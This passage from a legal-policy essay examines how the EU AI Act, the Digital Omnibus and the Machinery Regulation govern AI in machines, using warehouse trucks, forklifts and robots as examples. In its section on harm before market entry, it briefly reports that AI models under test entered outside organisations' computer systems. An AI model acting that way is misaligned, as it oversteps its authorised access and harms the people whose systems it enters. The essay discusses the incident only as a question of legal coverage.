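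If a bad route could instead send the truck down a ramp too steep for its brakes, the optimiser would be a safety component under the AI Act, as Article 6(1b) now makes explicit. It would probably still not be high-risk, because the truck is not on the machinery lists and the optimiser does not ensure a safety function in the machinery sense. If the truck also has a learning detector, the truck needs a notified body, but only for the detector. An optimiser that could damage goods but not endanger anyone is now probably not a safety component, since Article 6(1b) does not mention property.

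Whether the maintenance predictor is a safety component depends on what it monitors. If it estimates when the battery will lose capacity, so that the operator can avoid downtime, it is not a safety component. If it estimates brake wear, the draft guidelines treat it as one, because they count detecting worn parts as a safety function when their failure could hurt someone. The manufacturer cannot necessarily avoid this by advertising the predictor as a way to cut costs, because if technicians rely on its alerts and stop inspecting the brakes, a missed warning could endanger people.

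Even the brake predictor is high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessment. A frozen predictor that only alerts a technician probably doesn't need one. For a predictor that keeps learning, the requirement depends on whether it "ensures" a safety function. It seems doubtful that an alert does so when a person must still act on it, but the argument is stronger if the predictor can stop the truck from starting. The amendment does not change the predictor's classification.

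### Whether the move leaves a two-year gap

Ståhl and Romani argue that the Omnibus leaves AI safeguards for machinery unsettled until August 2028. They describe a forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking that fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all products under Article 6(1), including those still in Section A, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for the uses in the AI Act's Annex III start earlier, on 2 December 2027. The two years do not come from the move to Section B, because the forklift's manufacturer would have had no high-risk duties before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Workers lost a year of protection because of the general postponement.

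Even under Section A, the duties would not have applied to every machine on that date. Under the amended Article 111(2), a manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling identical units without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The Commission has not yet decided whether the delegated acts will contain a similar exemption.

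Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. They are right about data quality, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but the Regulation has some rules for learning systems, which apply from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Regulation's essential requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime. If the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, the machine must record its safety decisions, but the Regulation would give the driver and the safety representative in the example no right to see the records.

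If the braking system is frozen and built in, it may not be self-evolving, so it might never have been high-risk, even when machinery was in Section A. The example therefore shows a weakness in both versions of the law that moving machinery back to Section A would not fix.

The unions have a stronger case about what happens after August 2028. EUROGIP describes the change as a reorganisation of duties rather than their removal, but adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Article 2(2) exempts machinery from the AI Act's requirements whether or not the replacements are ready. If the Commission misses the deadline, manufacturers of products in Section A will have to meet the high-risk requirements, while machinery manufacturers will have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. The same will happen in part if the delegated acts omit some of these requirements,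 because the AI Act's versions will still not apply to machinery.

Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had launched a proposal, but no draft delegated act appears to have been public by early December. They want the Commission to finish well before the deadline and to publish a timetable with milestones. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another two. The Commission should therefore send both institutions the final text by the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will need it earlier still if they have to change the design of a safety system.

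## The debate over product-safety law as a model for AI

Since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legal scholars have debated whether product-safety law is a good way to regulate AI. The Omnibus did not resolve that debate when it settled which law regulates AI in machines.

### What the AI Act took from product law

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the AI Act's wording to a 2008 EU decision that set out the New Legislative Framework. The Act gives the manufacturer's role to the "provider", the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. For high-risk systems, it also adopts the rest of the framework, including essential requirements, harmonised standards, the CE marking and market surveillance. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025),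 the Act kept this basis through the negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

The AI Act also departs from the template by protecting fundamental rights, which *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as unusual for a law of this kind. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that product laws normally set the same requirements for everything they cover and vary only how strictly compliance is checked. The AI Act varies the requirements themselves, and most AI systems face hardly any. Yet the 2021 draft harmonised the sale of all AI systems, so it might have stopped member states from adding rules for systems on which the EU had imposed none.

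### The case for the approach

The usual argument for putting duties on the maker is that the maker knows the design best. Critics accept this for physical goods. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Edwards (2022) agrees that the manufacturer of a dishwasher or toy knows best how to make it safe. Duties before sale also require the maker to look for faults before anyone gets hurt.

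Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that abstract legal requirements provide stability while technology changes quickly, because the details can go in standards, which are easier to update. For example, the rule that a fault in a control system must not create a hazard was written for conventional electronics but applies equally to a computer running a trained detector. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, adds that the freedom to choose a technical solution encourages new products. Mahler also disputes the view that the Machinery Regulation has little to offer on smart robots, pointing out that it covers supervision, limits on learning and robots that share a space with people.

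Machinery law also reserves outside checks by notified bodies for the riskier categories, which keeps costs down for everyone else. The AI Act copied less of this approach than it appears to. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that the draft described notified bodies at length but gave them almost nothing to do. Only some biometric systems needed one, and even those could avoid it once standards existed. Under the final Act, providers still assess themselves for every other use in Annex III, whether or not there are standards to follow. The AI Act is weaker than machinery law on this point, because a manufacturer of a saw or press on the machinery list would need a notified body if there were no standards to follow.

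The Omnibus made one small move in the opposite direction. Recital 35, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, makes the Commission responsible for assessing systems before sale if they need a third-party assessment and its own AI regulator, the AI Office, supervises them. This is closer to the regulation of medicines, where a public authority does the assessment.

Authorities can withdraw or recall a dangerous product. This power works well for AI that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off for everyone at once. It is much less useful for a model that people have already downloaded.

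*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) defends the AI Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the harms of a new technology are hard to foresee early on, but the technology is hard to change once they are clear. The paper argues that supervised test programmes and real-world testing let regulators act early and still adapt. It also cites aviation and pharmaceuticals to show that regulation can support innovation. These examples are better evidence for safety regulation in general than for the AI Act, because authorities in both sectors approve products before use, while most AI providers certify their own systems.

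Industry has defended the machinery approach for a different reason. Robotics 24/7's *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act* reports that four leaders of European robotics organisations wanted both draft laws to rely on self-declaration, with stronger enforcement of the existing machinery rules. Their members would have saved money, but many critics share their view on enforcement.

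### Systems that change after the assessment

Edwards writes that "AI is not a dishwasher" because its behaviour can change with new data, new uses and new connections to other software. A single assessment before sale may therefore soon be out of date.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act deals with this problem by letting the provider plan for change. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how it will keep the system compliant. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint from the company Wybe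 Labs, compares limits of this kind to the change-control plans that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for medical devices. The agency reviews those plans itself, whereas many providers under the AI Act would approve their own.

The idea works well for a change engineers can specify, such as recalibrating a camera. But a provider can usually describe only how a system will learn and which tests it must pass, because what it learns depends on data nobody has seen yet.

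Small changes can also add up. Suppose the warehouse truck's detector misses one person in 10,000, and the plan allows each nightly update to raise that rate by up to 1%. After a year of the worst permitted updates, the rate would be about 38 times as high (1.01^365), and the truck would miss one person in 265. The plan therefore needs to require that each version be compared with the one originally assessed, not just with the previous night's. Eide and Holt propose measuring compliance this way, as the distance from a certified baseline, but concede that no single number can capture it.

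Drift can affect even a system that never changes. Suppose the detector is frozen, and in winter a fifth of the people it encounters wear dark hooded jackets that were rare in its training images. If it misses one in 500 of the people in these jackets, its overall miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,100. With 200 encounters a day, it would miss somebody about every 10 days instead of every 50. Nobody has modified the system, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in humanoid robots, most of which run frozen models while their tasks and surroundings change and their joints wear. The paper calls for evaluations that follow a robot over its whole working life, but reports finding no benchmark designed for humanoids that learn after deployment.

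The problem is worse for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions using other software. What an agent stores in its memory can change its behaviour without any retraining. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace these changes.

Planning for change therefore requires monitoring. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect data after sale and check that the system still complies. Schneider and colleagues go further and propose doing part of the safety assessment during operation, with the machine continually estimating the risk around it and the state of its sensors. A simpler supervisory system, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, would take over if the learned part failed.

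Article 43(4) no longer applies to machinery, and it is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. Machinery has its own rule on "intended evolution", which also depends on what the manufacturer foresees.

### Products without a single purpose

A manufacturer assesses a product's risk by starting from its intended use. Edwards gives the example of a facial recognition system that one customer uses to control entry to a prison and another uses to target advertising. Nobody can judge the system's risk without knowing how it will be used. An AI system may also have several developers. In Edwards's second example, an academic publishes an algorithm, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company sells the model as a service, and a government department uses the service for something high-risk. The department is then responsible for a system whose training data it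 may never have seen.

The final AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also test the models, secure them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the duties for high-risk systems.

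This partly answers Edwards's objection that an earlier draft did not hold the original developers responsible. The legislators also conceded the main point, because they did not try to fit these models into the product template. The models need no CE marking or notified body, and a provider that follows the official code of practice gets no presumption of conformity.

The problem remains for robots. Mahler notes that machinery law defines a machine as parts joined together "for a specific application", but expects the definition to cover most robots. A manufacturer could describe a humanoid's application as "handling objects indoors", but would then have to assess an enormous range of situations. The truck's engineers needed about 30,000 test encounters to support one claim about one task. At that rate, a robot with 200 tasks would need six million encounters, unless its engineers could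 show that success at one task predicts success at others. The manufacturer could instead approve a short list of tasks and block the rest, which would make the assessment feasible but give up much of the robot's value.

### Harms other than injury

Machinery law exists mainly to prevent injury, though in some cases it also protects property and the environment. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists other harms that robots could cause. A home robot could record the people it lives with, a peacekeeping robot could treat people differently because of their skin colour, and the owners of robot fleets could gain economic power while workers lose their jobs.

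Mahler responds that safety is a basic human need and so a sensible place to start, and that broader rules for robots can build on the Machinery Regulation later. This is convincing for a warehouse truck, especially as data protection and employment law cover some of the other harms. It is much less convincing for software that ranks job applicants, where discrimination is the main danger and nobody is likely to be physically hurt.

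The AI Act tries to address harms to both product safety and fundamental rights with one procedure. Almada and Petit (2025) warn in *The EU AI Act* that this combination can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two. One difference is how each treats residual risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that providers of high-risk systems apply controls and then leave whatever risk they judge acceptable, which it calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". An engineer can compare the chance of a collision with the cost of better brakes. No comparable calculation can set an acceptable amount of discrimination, and a low average error rate does not justify treating an individual unfairly.

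Edwards also objected that the draft gave people affected by AI no way to complain and paid little attention to harm to groups. The final Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Certain organisations, mainly public bodies, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. None of these provisions applies to AI regulated only as machinery.

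### Late standards

In 2021 the Commission expected the first AI standards in 2024 or 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, only the standard on quality management had completed public comment by January 2026, and six others were still confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip a final vote on the most delayed drafts to finish by the end of 2026. Recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus cite these delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and says the EU has only gained time.

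The postponement exposes a weakness in relying on broad goals. Companies find it hard to comply with such goals without standards, so when the standards are late, legislators come under pressure to delay the law too.

Machinery has many more standards, but adapting them to the new Regulation has still taken a lot of work. In April 2026 the European Commission told its expert group that a review of about 670 machinery standards was nearly complete. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) explains that the review covers only new or changed requirements, including those on AI-based safety functions, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. The Commission intends to keep nearly all the standards and add a restriction to any that do not cover a new requirement. Manufacturers could then keep using an old standard for brakes and guards, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity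 for a trained detector.

This is a sensible way to change laws without losing decades of engineering knowledge, but it does not produce the missing AI standards. Schneider and colleagues say that existing safety standards give too little guidance on cooperative automated systems because the standards were written for closed machines with little automation.

There is also a dispute about who should write the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect the AI Act's real rules to be made through standardisation, because AI providers have the same economic reasons to follow standards as machine manufacturers do. Consumer groups often lack the money and expertise to take part, and the European Parliament cannot veto the standards. Even setting a machine's stopping distance involves a judgement about acceptable risk. Engineers are qualified to estimate that risk, but they have no special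 authority to decide what counts as fair treatment.

### Thin evidence and weak enforcement

To match checks to risk, regulators have to know which products hurt people. The European Commission has hired a contractor, CSIL, to analyse accident data, partly to help decide whether to change the list in the Machinery Regulation's Annex I. According to the Commission's minutes, CSIL found that national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and that countries reported accidents in different ways. CSIL also tried to include accidents outside work, but the structure of the European Injury Database was incompatible with its other data, so the study concentrates on workplaces. This is a serious limitation for products like garden machines and, in future, household robots.

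Both governments and industry wanted to know whether the machine was at fault in each accident. CECE notes that current EU data give limited help in distinguishing design failures from misuse. Learning systems will make this harder, because investigators will need to know which version of the software was running and what it had detected. The incident reports that the AI Act requires should eventually help, but those duties do not apply yet.

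Enforcement has similar problems. In April 2026 the Commission told the expert group that market surveillance authorities were under-resourced, that outdated rules were failing to keep non-compliant products out of the EU, and that law-abiding companies were at a disadvantage. Edwards had already argued that these authorities are far less active than data protection authorities, which themselves face heavy criticism. Another critique, *The European Union's AI Act*, says that the Act hands key regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight. Weak enforcement is a serious problem for the Act because it relies heavily on self-certification, which depends on a real chance that somebody will check.

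Better funding and stronger powers are the obvious remedy, and neither would require a different kind of law. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. This may help with the biggest technology companies, but it does not provide more inspectors for machinery such as warehouse trucks.

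### Harm before market entry

Most duties in product law begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Edwards argued in 2022 that regulators should consider AI risks throughout a system's life, not just at market entry. For machinery, the gap in protection before sale is small, because an unfinished crane can injure only people near it, and workplace-safety law protects the staff. An AI model connected to the internet can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it. In 2026, models being tested at several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research and development exemption covers such testing.

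The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, for which the AI Act has separate rules. Those rules are written for companies that intend to test in the real world, so it is unclear how they apply when a test reaches the real world by accident. Companies also cannot avoid the law by keeping a finished system for themselves, because using it for its intended purpose counts as putting it into service.

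The rules for general-purpose models apply at an earlier stage. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training ends. The duty depends on how the company trains the model rather than when it sells it, a departure from the product-safety approach that was never necessary in machinery law.
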